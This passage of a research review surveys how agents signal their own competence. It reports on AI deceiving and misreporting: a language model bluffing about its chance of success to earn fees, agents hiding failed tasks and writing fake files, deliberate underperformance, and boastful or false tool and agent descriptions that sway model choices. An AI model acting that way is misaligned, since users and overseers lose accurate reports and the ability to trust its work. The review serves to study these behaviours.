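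The agents in this model can't control the signals about their own competence. They can't exaggerate or withhold a bad result. They also can't make their results harder to read, although every agent in the basic model would gain by doing so. If agents knew their own scores and could blur their results, neighbours might treat blurred results as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyers treat a seller's silence. The model leaves out this inference.

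### Why agents in a large network learn slowly

Agents can also learn by watching what others do. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) studies agents that try to discover a fixed fact over many periods. Suppose the fact is whether an outside contractor is competent. Each month, every agent receives a private clue that is right with probability 0.9, then decides whether to use the contractor. Each agent sees its neighbours' past decisions but not their clues.

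The chance that an agent makes the wrong decision in month t eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r is its speed of learning. An agent on its own has a speed of 0.51, so its chance of a mistake falls by about 40 per cent a month. If n agents shared all their clues, they would learn n times as fast.

Agents that see only each other's decisions learn much more slowly than agents that share their clues. Huang and colleagues prove that if every agent can observe every other, directly or through a chain of neighbours, all of them learn at the same speed in equilibrium. That speed is at most twice the strength of the strongest possible clue. A clue's strength is the logarithm of how many times likelier it is if the contractor is competent than if not. Here the limit is 2 × ln(0.9/0.1) = 4.4, less than ten times the speed of a single agent. A thousand agents therefore learn more slowly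 than ten that share their clues, and at least 99 per cent of the information in the clues is wasted.

The proof that all agents learn at the same speed relies on imitation. Let L be an agent's expected loss this month compared with always making the right decision, and let L′ be its neighbour's expected loss last month. The agent weights each month's payoff by δ times the weight of the month before, where δ is below 1, and scales the weights to add up to 1. Even if it never makes another mistake, its total loss from now on is at least (1 − δ)L. It could instead copy the neighbour's last decision for ever, for a total loss of L′. In equilibrium it can't do worse than that, so

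(1 − δ)L ≤ L′

With δ = 0.9, an agent's loss is at most ten times its neighbour's. A fixed factor of ten doesn't change how fast the loss shrinks, and at a speed of 0.51 it amounts to a constant delay of about four and a half months. An agent therefore learns at least as fast as any neighbour it watches. The same holds along the chains that lead from one agent to another and back, so both learn at the same speed.

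Agents cannot keep learning faster than this limit, because their neighbours' decisions would eventually become stronger evidence than all the private clues an agent could have collected. Everyone would then follow their neighbours and ignore their own clues, so decisions would stop carrying new information and learning would slow down.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that learning speed is limited even when agents cooperate. Whatever strategies they follow, at least one agent learns no faster than a fixed rate. When clues are right 90 per cent of the time, that rate is 1.76, or about 3.4 times the speed of a single agent. The limit arises because each decision has to be the agent's best choice and also inform others about its clues. An agent that almost always chooses correctly has to follow the crowd even when its own clues point the other way, so others learn little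 from its choice.

In a large network, a planner could bring every agent close to Brandl's limit by having agents follow their own clues when those are strong and the majority otherwise. But each agent could learn faster by always following the majority, so self-interested agents wouldn't keep to the plan.

Some agents can learn faster than the limit if information flows in only one direction. In a star-shaped network where the central agent watches everyone and nobody watches it, the central agent's learning speed grows with the size of the network, while the others learn no faster than they would alone. The results of Huang and colleagues describe the long run and may reveal little about the first few months, although their calculations for short-sighted agents on a line showed the same slow learning within ten periods.

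Agents in these models don't send messages. If they could pass honest reports of their clues along the links, every clue would reach everyone after a delay, and the speed of learning would again grow with the number of agents. Showing clues only to direct neighbours helps less. Brandl proves that the limit on learning speed then rises only in proportion to the largest number of agents whose clues any one agent sees, including itself.

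The agents also have little reason to mislead one another, because each one's payoff depends only on its own decisions. A patient agent might make a worse decision in order to draw out information, but it never tries to look more able than it is. The decisions are about the contractor, who has no say in what the agents learn.

### When hiding an opinion is a move

In *Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network*, Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel (2016) describe "games of influence" in which every agent holds a yes-or-no opinion on each issue. In each round, an agent can show an opinion, hide it or do nothing, but it can't lie. An agent changes its opinion only if every visible opinion among the agents it trusts differs from its own.

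Suppose Ann thinks that a contractor is competent, while Bob and Jesse don't. Bob trusts Ann, and Jesse trusts both Ann and Bob. Ann wants Jesse to eventually agree with her. If Ann shows her opinion in every round, Bob adopts it in the first. Jesse may still see Bob's old opinion in that round and keep her own, but in the second round Bob agrees with Ann, so Jesse is persuaded. Bob can't prevent this by hiding his opinion, because Jesse would then see only Ann's.

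If Jesse trusts only Bob, Bob can block Ann by hiding his opinion in every round. (In the paper, he blocks her by showing it, but by the second round he would be showing the opinion he had adopted from Ann.) Grandi and colleagues conclude that an agent can guarantee its influence over another only if it has exclusive control over the other's opinion. Otherwise, someone else can show a contrary opinion and prevent agreement.

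Hiding opinions can also help a group agree. Suppose five agents all trust one another and want everyone to consider the contractor competent, but only two of them think so. In equilibrium, those two show their opinion and the other three hide theirs. The three then see only favourable opinions and change their minds. Everyone gets what they want, so nobody has a reason to act differently. The same strategy works whenever at least one agent starts with a favourable opinion, whether or not the contractor is competent.

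This works because the agents, unlike Grossman's buyers, don't treat silence as a bad sign. The game also has no measure of competence. An agent's influence depends on who trusts it, and that trust never changes, however often the agent is wrong. Grandi and colleagues leave lying and changes to the network for future work, so an agent can choose when to speak but can't overstate its ability, and its neighbours can't cut it off for being wrong.

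## The Confidence Game: an AI agent paid each time it is relied on

In the Confidence Game, unlike in Grandi and colleagues' games, an AI agent can lie about its chance of success, and the user who hears the claim can stop relying on the agent. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium if the agent earns a fee for every task it attracts, even though a failure can damage its reputation. They also had a language model play the agent and told it the true chance of success on each task. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it was likely to fail.

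### The user's decision

A user has a task that is worth 1 to her once it is done. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10. The agent may fail, and it keeps the fee either way. (These values come from the experiment, but the theorems hold for others too.)

If she does the task herself, she gains 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. If she delegates it to an agent that succeeds with probability p, she gains p − 0.10 on average. She should therefore delegate when p is above 0.60. For a reward r, an effort e and a fee c, she compares rp − c with r − e, so her threshold is

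1 − (e − c)/r

The agent privately learns whether a task is easy or hard for it. It succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. A user who knew which kind of task she had would delegate the easy ones and do the hard ones herself, but she sees only the agent's report of its success probability, which is either high (0.85) or low (0.15). The agent is bluffing when it gives a high report on a hard task.

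The user doesn't know whether the agent is able or weak, or whether it is honest or strategic. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy and has an overall competence of 0.71, while a weak one finds 20 per cent easy and has an overall competence of 0.29. An honest agent always reports the truth, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Unless she delegates a task, the user doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded at it.

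### Two reputations at once

The agent has separate reputations for honesty and ability, and a single event can raise one and lower the other. Suppose the user initially thinks the agent is honest with probability 0.7 and able with probability 0.5, and expects strategic agents to report high on every task. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs.

| What the user has seen | Belief that the agent is honest | Belief that it is able |
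|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A high report | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| A high report, then a success | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| A high report, then a failure | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| A low report | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A high report makes the agent look more able, because able agents have more easy tasks. It also makes the agent look less honest, because strategic agents always report high and honest ones do so only half the time. Only an honest agent would send a low report, but doing so makes it look less able, because the report reveals a hard task and weak agents have more of those.

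When the agent reports low confidence, the user does the task herself and never learns how the agent would have done. The agent loses the fee but avoids a probable failure. A strategic agent that cares about the next fee may therefore admit that a task is hard to protect its reputation.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest. She then delegates after a high report and does the task herself after a low one. A strategic agent with a hard task can bluff and collect the fee, though it will probably fail. But the user thinks that every high report comes from an easy task, and easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time whether the agent is honest or strategic, able or weak. She therefore attributes the failure to bad luck and doesn't change her beliefs about the agent, so it faces no penalty for bluffing.

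With the same starting beliefs, an honest low report would earn the agent nothing in either round, while the bluff would earn it both fees. The honest report would lower the user's belief that the agent is able from 0.5 to 0.2. In the second round, she would then expect even a task with a high report to succeed with probability 0.58, so she would do it herself.

Failures can hurt an agent only if the user suspects that some high reports are bluffs, so reputation can deter some bluffing but never all of it.

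The proof for the first round assumes that the two players don't settle on a second-round outcome that is worse for both than another equilibrium. Without this assumption, honest reporting remains possible, but only when the agent earns the same whichever report it sends.

### When a bluff is worth the risk

In the second and last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it always reports high. The user takes this into account. If her belief is 0.7 in the agent's honesty and 0.5 in its ability, there is a 0.5 probability that the task is easy and a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 probability that it is hard but a strategic agent calls it easy. After a high report, the agent therefore succeeds with probability (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) / 0.65 = 0.69, and she delegates.

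In the first round, the agent has to consider whether she will still delegate to it after seeing it fail. If strategic agents always bluff, she should expect a high report to be followed by success at the rates in the table, which gives one rate for the start and one for the second round. Her belief in the agent's ability starts at 0.5 in every row.

| Initial belief that the agent is honest | At the start | After a success | After a failure | Region |
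|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | – | – | Distrusted |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Fragile |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.50 | Fragile |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.62 | Robust |

In the robust region, the user's estimate stays above 0.60 even after a failure. Bluffing earns a fee and risks nothing, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.

In the fragile region, an agent that fails once loses the next fee. Let δ be the weight it gives to the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next. If it bluffs on a hard task, it gains δ but has a 0.85 probability of failing and losing 1 − δ. Bluffing is worthwhile if δ is greater than 0.85 × (1 − δ), that is, if δ is above 0.46. An agent that values both fees equally has a δ of 0.5, so it bluffs every time.

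There is also an exposed region, where the agent loses the user's trust even if it succeeds. Suppose she is fairly sure that the agent is honest (probability 0.85) but almost certain that it is weak (probability 0.025 that it is able). She rarely expects a high report from such an agent, so when she gets one, her belief in its honesty drops to 0.55. A success raises that belief only to 0.78, and her estimate for the next high report is 0.57. The agent will lose the next fee whatever happens, so it bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee more than the next one. Otherwise it bluffs on only some hard tasks.

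### Why patience doesn't reduce bluffing

In equilibrium, a patient agent in the fragile region bluffs on only some hard tasks. Bluffing on all of them would be too risky, but if it never bluffed, the user would excuse every failure, which would give it a reason to bluff. It therefore bluffs just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to trust it again. With starting beliefs of 0.7 and 0.5, it bluffs on 33 per cent of hard tasks.

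The undecided user then forgives failures often enough to make the agent indifferent between bluffing and admitting that the task is hard. She forgives 61 per cent of failures if δ is 0.25, and 94 per cent if the agent is more patient and δ is 0.05. In both cases the agent bluffs on 33 per cent of hard tasks, because that rate depends only on what leaves her undecided.

More trust can also lead to more bluffing. If the user's initial belief in the agent's honesty is 0.8 instead of 0.7, the agent bluffs on 55 per cent of hard tasks, and at 0.9, which is in the robust region, it bluffs on all of them. The pattern doesn't hold at 0.5, where the agent bluffs on 65 per cent of hard tasks because a low report would make it look so weak that the user might not delegate to it again.

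These rates apply to a game of two rounds. Arghal and colleagues use the second round to represent everything that comes later. In a longer game, though, the agent would still have a reputation to protect in round two and might not bluff on every hard task. They also note that the single user could represent many users who share all their information.

### Understating in the Confidence Game

Agents in AgentSociety understate their competence because a neighbour can claim more of the payment if they report a higher level. In the Confidence Game, the fee is 0.10 whatever the agent reports, so agents don't have this motive. An agent gains by reporting an easy task as hard only if the user prefers to delegate tasks that agents call hard.

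This can happen if strategic agents reverse the usual meaning of the reports. Let h be the share of honest agents. High reports come from a share h + (1 − h)σ⁺ of easy tasks and a share (1 − h)σ⁻ of hard ones, where σ⁺ and σ⁻ are the rates at which strategic agents report high on easy and hard tasks. A low report is at least as good a sign as a high one only if the second share is at least as large as the first, or

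σ⁻ − σ⁺ ≥ h/(1 − h)

The left side can't exceed 1, so h can't exceed one half. In equilibrium, the user has to believe that honest agents are a minority.

In an example from Arghal and colleagues, the user starts out believing that the agent is honest with probability 0.3 and able with probability 0.7, and δ is 0.25. Strategic agents report every easy task as hard and 58 per cent of hard tasks as easy. Tasks reported as hard then succeed with probability 0.61, and tasks reported as easy with probability 0.53, so the user delegates the tasks that agents call hard and does the ones they call easy herself.

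It is hard to see how an agent and a user would arrive at such an arrangement. An equilibrium in which agents only bluff also exists at the same beliefs, and in it the user can treat high reports as the better sign, as she normally would.

### Reputation in older models

Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets*, divides economic models of reputation into those where reputation improves outcomes and those where it makes them worse.

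Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, showed that concern for a future career can make a manager work harder. In his basic model, a manager's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and set the next wage according to how talented the manager seems, so the manager puts in extra effort to look talented. Employers expect this and subtract the expected effort, so they aren't fooled, but a manager who worked less than they expected would look less talented than he is. Holmström compares this to a rat race. If talent doesn't change, the extra effort fades as employers learn how talented the manager is.

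In Holmström's model, employers can correct for the manager's effort because they know how much to subtract. The user in the Confidence Game knows how often strategic agents bluff, but can't tell which reports are bluffs.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants to seem well informed. Suppose an analyst's private information about a stock is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone initially thinks the stock has a 0.8 chance of rising. If her information points to a fall, the chance of a rise is still 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. She is more likely to be right, and so to look well informed, if she predicts a rise. In this example she reports honestly only if the initial chance is between 0.3 and 0.7. But her client later sees what the stock did, whatever she predicted, so she can't avoid being tested.

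In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) describe a case where clients learn about an expert only if they hire him, as in the Confidence Game. Suppose dishonest mechanics replace engines unnecessarily. An honest mechanic may then avoid even a necessary replacement because it would make him look dishonest. Customers who expect this have no reason to hire him, so his concern for his reputation destroys the whole value of the trade. In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) trace the problem to two conditions. Clients can choose not to hire, and everything that would make them want to hire an expert might also be a sign of a bad one.

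Reputation does less damage in the Confidence Game than in a 2015 model by Camara and Dupuis, partly because the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, and so loses it by discouraging delegation. In the 2015 model, according to Arghal and colleagues, the adviser's only reward is his reputation. He loses nothing by recommending inaction, which keeps anyone from learning whether he was right.

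### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave it the rules, the user's beliefs and its true chance of success, and asked it to choose a report for the first round. They used 100 combinations of the user's two beliefs and the weight δ. For each combination, they asked 20 times about an easy task and 20 times about a hard one, which produced 3,999 valid answers in total.

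The model reported high on 98.3 per cent of easy tasks and 56.0 per cent of hard ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 combinations, and on 90 per cent of the hard tasks in the most extreme one.

Because the model knew its true chance of success, these reports can't be honest mistakes like the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found. But the prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose report didn't have to match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its total fees. The experiment therefore shows how the model plays this role and doesn't measure how often it would bluff if a company simply paid for each task.

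The wording of the prompt also made a large difference.

| What the prompt included | Hard tasks reported as easy |
|---|---|
| The rules, and that a strategic agent's report need not be true | 86% |
| Also that the user is rational | 83% |
| Also a request to predict what the user will do | 71% |
| The rules, the user's rationality, the effect of this report on the next round, and an instruction to consider both rounds | 62% |
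| The same, but with a request to write out the expected payoff of each report in each round | 56% |

The headline figure of 56 per cent is therefore the lowest of the five. The model generally bluffed less when the prompt drew its attention to the consequences. (In a sixth version, which gave little more than the payoffs, it often assumed that a dishonest agent always reports the opposite of the truth. Arghal and colleagues left that version out of their results.)

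The next table compares the model's bluffing with the equilibrium. None of the combinations was in the exposed region.

| Region | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Robust, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fragile, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Fragile, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |

In the fragile region, the model on average bluffed roughly as the theory predicts, with its rate changing little up to a δ of 0.45 and then jumping. But the equilibrium rate ranges from 14 to 93 per cent depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rate hardly varied with them. In the robust region, the model bluffed far less than the theory predicts, and its rate jumped where the theory predicts no change. It acted as if a failure could make the user stop trusting it, which could not happen in that region.

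The experiment provides little evidence about understating. The model reported only 33 easy tasks as hard, and it never adopted the reversed pattern that would make this profitable.

### What the model got wrong about the user

The prompt that asked for expected payoffs shows that the model's play departed from the theory because its payoff estimates were wrong. In 95 per cent of the cases where it gave the two reports different total values, it chose the one with the higher value.

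First, the model underestimated how willing the user was to delegate. In cases where she was certain to delegate after a high report, its estimates put the probability at only 0.68 on average. It also underestimated how secure its reputation was. In the robust region, it was sure to earn the next fee whatever it reported on a hard task, but on average it expected only 44 per cent of that fee.

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how an agent would behave if it had the model's estimates of the next round but a correct view of the current one. In the robust region, such an agent's bluffing would jump by 17 percentage points between the lower values of δ and the highest, close to the 16 points they measured. The model's restraint there seems to come from overly pessimistic estimates of the user, and if so, a model with more accurate estimates would bluff more.

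This explanation depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked the model to predict the user's decision instead of writing out payoffs, it often failed to act on its own prediction. This failure accounted for 61 per cent of the earnings it missed, and wrong predictions accounted for the other 39 per cent.

### Confidence on real mathematics questions

In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark. They asked each question both on its own and as a task in the game, and each time the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The results cover 1,088 such pairs from 478 questions.

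| | Asked on its own | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, so the doubling is weaker evidence of strategic exaggeration than it first appears. The researchers couldn't determine why the game made the answers worse. Accuracy still dropped when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer replies or removed the instruction to reason about the game.

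The last row matters more to a user, because she needs to know which answers to trust. The models studied by Hasani Balyani and colleagues mostly exaggerated by a fixed amount, which a receiver could subtract. But in this game 56 per cent of the reports were exactly 1.0, and subtracting the same amount from each of them doesn't help a user tell the good answers from the bad. When the model reported at least 0.9, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent of the time within it.

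### What the bluffs cost the user

The user gains 0.85 − 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself, and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. One successful bluff therefore cancels the gain from almost two easy tasks.

Arghal and colleagues calculated the user's losses over two rounds. They used the model's measured reports for the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second. The table applies their method to a user who takes reports at face value and deals only with strategic agents.

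| Agent | User's gain if it reported honestly | User's gain with bluffing | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.40 | 0.26 | 36% |
| Weak | 0.10 | −0.46 | 562% |

A weak agent has many hard tasks to bluff about, so the user would be much better off without it. If all agents are strategic, she gains from delegating only if at least 64 per cent of them are able. More able agents do less damage because they find fewer tasks hard, but even if every agent is able, she loses more than a third of what honest reports would have given her.

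If honest and able agents are as common as the user thinks, she loses 68 per cent of the gains from delegation across all the combinations of beliefs. With other prompts, the loss is as high as 85 per cent. About two-thirds of the loss occurs in the second round, where the researchers assumed the bluffing instead of measuring it. They also applied an able agent's bluffing rate to weak agents. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when told it was weak, so the true losses from weak agents are probably somewhat lower.

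A wiser user, who knows how often strategic agents bluff, can avoid only part of this loss. In the second round, for example, the user believes with probability 0.3 that the agent is honest and with probability 0.5 that it is able. Honest reports would bring her an average gain of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. If she takes the actual reports at face value, bluffs reduce this by 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575, leaving her with a loss of 0.0325. A wiser user sees that high reports are too unreliable, does everything herself and breaks even. She avoids the loss of 0.0325 but still misses the gain of 0.125, because she can't tell which tasks are easy.

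Across all the combinations, 71 per cent of the loss is unrecoverable. The share rises with trust, from 59 per cent when the user's belief in the agent's honesty is 0.1 to 95 per cent when it is 0.9. A user who trusts the agent that much is usually right to delegate after a high report, so knowing about the bluffs rarely changes what she does.

Knowing that agents bluff can hurt a user who misjudges them. If all the agents are strategic and more than 73 per cent are able, a user who takes reports at face value does better on average than one who knows the bluffing rate but underestimates the agents' ability. The second user turns down too many agents that would have done the work well.

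The user in this calculation has few other ways to protect herself. There is only one agent, so she can't compare its report with a rival's, and she has no network of neighbours to tell her about its past failures. She also never delegates just to learn, as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues' experts do when they give a peer with a short record the benefit of the doubt.

She can't change the payment either, though a refund and a small fine of 0.02 for each failed task would remove the agent's motive to bluff in the last round. With the refund alone, an agent that bluffs on a hard task would still earn 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 on average, because it succeeds 15 per cent of the time, compared with nothing for a low report. With the fine as well, it would lose 0.002 on average by bluffing, so it would do better to admit that the task is hard.

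## Self-descriptions of AI agents and tools in working systems

The user in the Confidence Game hears one number from one agent, but a program in a working system often has to choose among many agents or tools. It usually does so by reading short descriptions written by their developers. These descriptions are mostly cheap talk, because nobody has to check them and a false one carries no automatic penalty. Many language models still rely on them heavily.

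### What an agent card contains

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find one another and pass on tasks. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees it. According to Lumar's *A2A agent card*, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built the protocol into their agent platforms, but Lumar hadn't found anyone verifiably publishing an agent card on the open web.

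The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent to provide an agent card, a file that describes the agent to possible clients. The card gives the agent's name, version, the addresses where it takes requests, and a list of its skills. Each skill has a name, a description, and keywords, and may include example requests. The specification's sample card describes a route planner that offers to find the best driving route in current traffic.

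The card has no standard field for a success rate or a record of past work. Its "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send partial results while it works. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and defines them as things the agent is likely to succeed at, without stating how likely. Agents A and C from the opening example, which repair 90 and 30 of every 100 queries, could therefore publish identical cards.

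An agent can also keep some skills off its public card and show them only to clients that log in. Different receivers may then get different descriptions of the same agent, as in AgentSociety, though here the purpose is probably to control access.

A provider may digitally sign its card so that clients can verify that nobody has altered it since. Signing and verification are both optional, and in AG2, a toolkit for building agents, developers must turn each on separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. A signature prevents an impostor from changing the address on someone else's card, but a provider can still sign a false claim. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, therefore advises clients to verify the signature first and then decide whether they trust the organisation behind it. Signatures do help reputations form, because they tie each claim to a provider.

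Ghumare also points out that A2A does not define what skills mean and has no standard registry of agents. A client that needs a route planner must either keep its own list of agents or use a language model to read the cards and choose.

A program that assigns work based on agents' self-descriptions can choose the wrong agent even if nobody is dishonest. In *SW-A²-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can turn existing software into agents, one agent's self-description, or card, was so broad that it overshadowed an agent built on Spleeter, a specialised audio tool. Two chemistry agents had identical cards describing each as a generic software agent, so the program assigning the work had to guess between them.

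A client could ask a model to screen cards for false claims. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) tested nine models on 260 defective cards, 35 of which had deceptive skills. GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini each caught 89 per cent of those 35, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 69 per cent and Mistral Nemo caught 23 per cent. But a model that sees only the card can detect only implausible or inconsistent claims. It cannot detect the overstatement if an agent with a competence of 0.6 describes itself as one with a competence of 0.8 would.

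### Choosing between identical tools

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a tool's description affects a model's use of it. They gave a model a request and two tools that did the same thing, one with its original description and the other with an edited one, and counted how often the model used each tool correctly.

They presented each pair in both orders because order strongly affects the results. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 14 per cent.

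The table shows how many times as often the models used the tool with the edited description.

| What the edit added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupported claim to be the best, with a request for use | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A claim to have 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Of the single edits in the table, only the example gives the model useful information about the tool, yet a bare boast had a far larger effect. A Bayesian receiver would ignore the boast, because any developer can add it whether the tool is good or bad.

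These ratios overstate how easily a boast could get a model to choose a bad tool. The two tools were otherwise identical, so even a weak hint could decide the model's choice. The user also lost little, because either tool would do the job. Faghih and colleagues didn't test whether a boast can make a model choose a worse tool over a better one.

Boasting also helps less when rivals do it too. Across ten models, the boastful tool beat the original by 82 per cent to 7, but it lost by 37 per cent to 38 against a tool whose description combined several edits, including the same boast. A developer that doesn't boast loses most of the traffic to one that does, but once everyone boasts, nobody has much of an advantage, as with the identical claims of agents A and B in the opening example.

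*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) found a similar effect with skills, packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Editing only a skill's description made agents more likely to choose it over an equivalent one, and false advertising was among the most effective edits. The agents, one of which ran on GPT-5, were swayed even though they could open a skill and read its contents before choosing.

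### A market where agents buy and sell

In a market, the options differ and the buyer can ask questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which an assistant agent represents each customer and a service agent represents each business. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with live music, and gains only if the restaurant offers both. The assistant searches for restaurants, reads their descriptions, exchanges messages with some of them and pays for one of the offers it receives.

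Talking to businesses can help assistants serve customers. When the search returned the three businesses that best matched the request, assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash learned about prices and amenities by asking, and came close to the best possible result for customers. The businesses in these runs had no instructions to deceive them.

The researchers also had businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as awards they hadn't won and reviews that no customer had written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it made such claims.

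GPT-4.1 had been easy to sway in the experiment with identical tools. It probably did better here because it could compare menus, prices and amenities as well as awards. If so, false claims are most dangerous when the receiver has little other information, as is the case for a client reading an agent card.

However, the assistants were poor at comparing offers. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from offering, or even claiming, higher quality.

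Giving assistants more businesses to choose from didn't help either. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The market had no ratings or repeat customers, so a business faced no later penalty for claiming a false award. The experiment therefore shows how easily claims sway each model, but not whether reputation would keep businesses honest.

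### Whether agents know their own competence

Penalties can deter an agent from overstating its competence only if it knows its competence. In the opening example, a working repair earned 1 and a failed one lost 2, so agent B, with a competence of 0.6, did better to turn the job down. If B believed its competence was 0.8, it would expect to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so it would take the job and lose 0.2 on average.

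Barkan and colleagues put language models in a similar position. They offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. The model had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its results perfectly and accepted only the contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, they showed the model the results of its earlier contracts.

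Experience made some models more careful, but none became accurate. At the end, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its profit rose mainly because it accepted less work, since it was no better than before at telling which contracts it could do.

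The same experiment suggests that the models' high predictions were honest errors rather than strategic misstatements. A model that knew its limits and gave high figures only to impress would still have turned down contracts it expected to fail, because failure cost it money. The models' decisions were roughly what their stated predictions would justify, so they seem to have acted on those predictions. This isn't conclusive, because each model gave a prediction and a decision for the same contract and may simply have kept the two consistent.

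An honest mistake should stay the same whether or not a fee is at stake, so another test is to vary the reward and see whether the claim changes. The model in the Confidence Game reported somewhat higher confidence when its answers were part of the game.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances better once they have started work, by asking ten models for a new prediction after every step on 499 real software faults. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the beginning. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, but *Blind Spots* found overconfidence in later ones too.

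Poor self-knowledge also makes it harder for an agent to understate its ability. Suppose an agent solves 50 per cent of its tasks but believes it solves 80 per cent, and wants to appear to solve 60 per cent. It deliberately fails a quarter of its tasks, expecting to score 0.75 × 80 = 60 per cent, but it actually scores 0.75 × 50 = 37.5 per cent. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would undershoot their targets in this way by enough for an evaluator to notice.

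### Failures that agents conceal

In A2A, the agent that does a task also tells the client whether the task was completed or failed. A client that doesn't check the work therefore judges the agent by the agent's own report. A false description can then do lasting harm, because the client doesn't learn from the actual results.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how honest such reports are. They gave 200 tasks to agents running on 11 models. The agents couldn't complete the tasks as asked because, for example, a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The instructions didn't encourage lying, and an honest agent only had to report the problem. An agent that guessed or invented something still counted as honest if it disclosed this.

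The table shows how often agents hid the problem. The third row includes only cases where the agent also used the wrong file.

| What went wrong | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The agent couldn't open the file, but a similar one was next to it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
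| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

When the file to download didn't exist, agents on average wrote a fake one in 45 per cent of cases and gave no hint that it was fake. GPT-5 never did so without a disclosure, probably because OpenAI had trained it against deception, but it still concealed 62.5 per cent of the failures to open a file. (GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own.)

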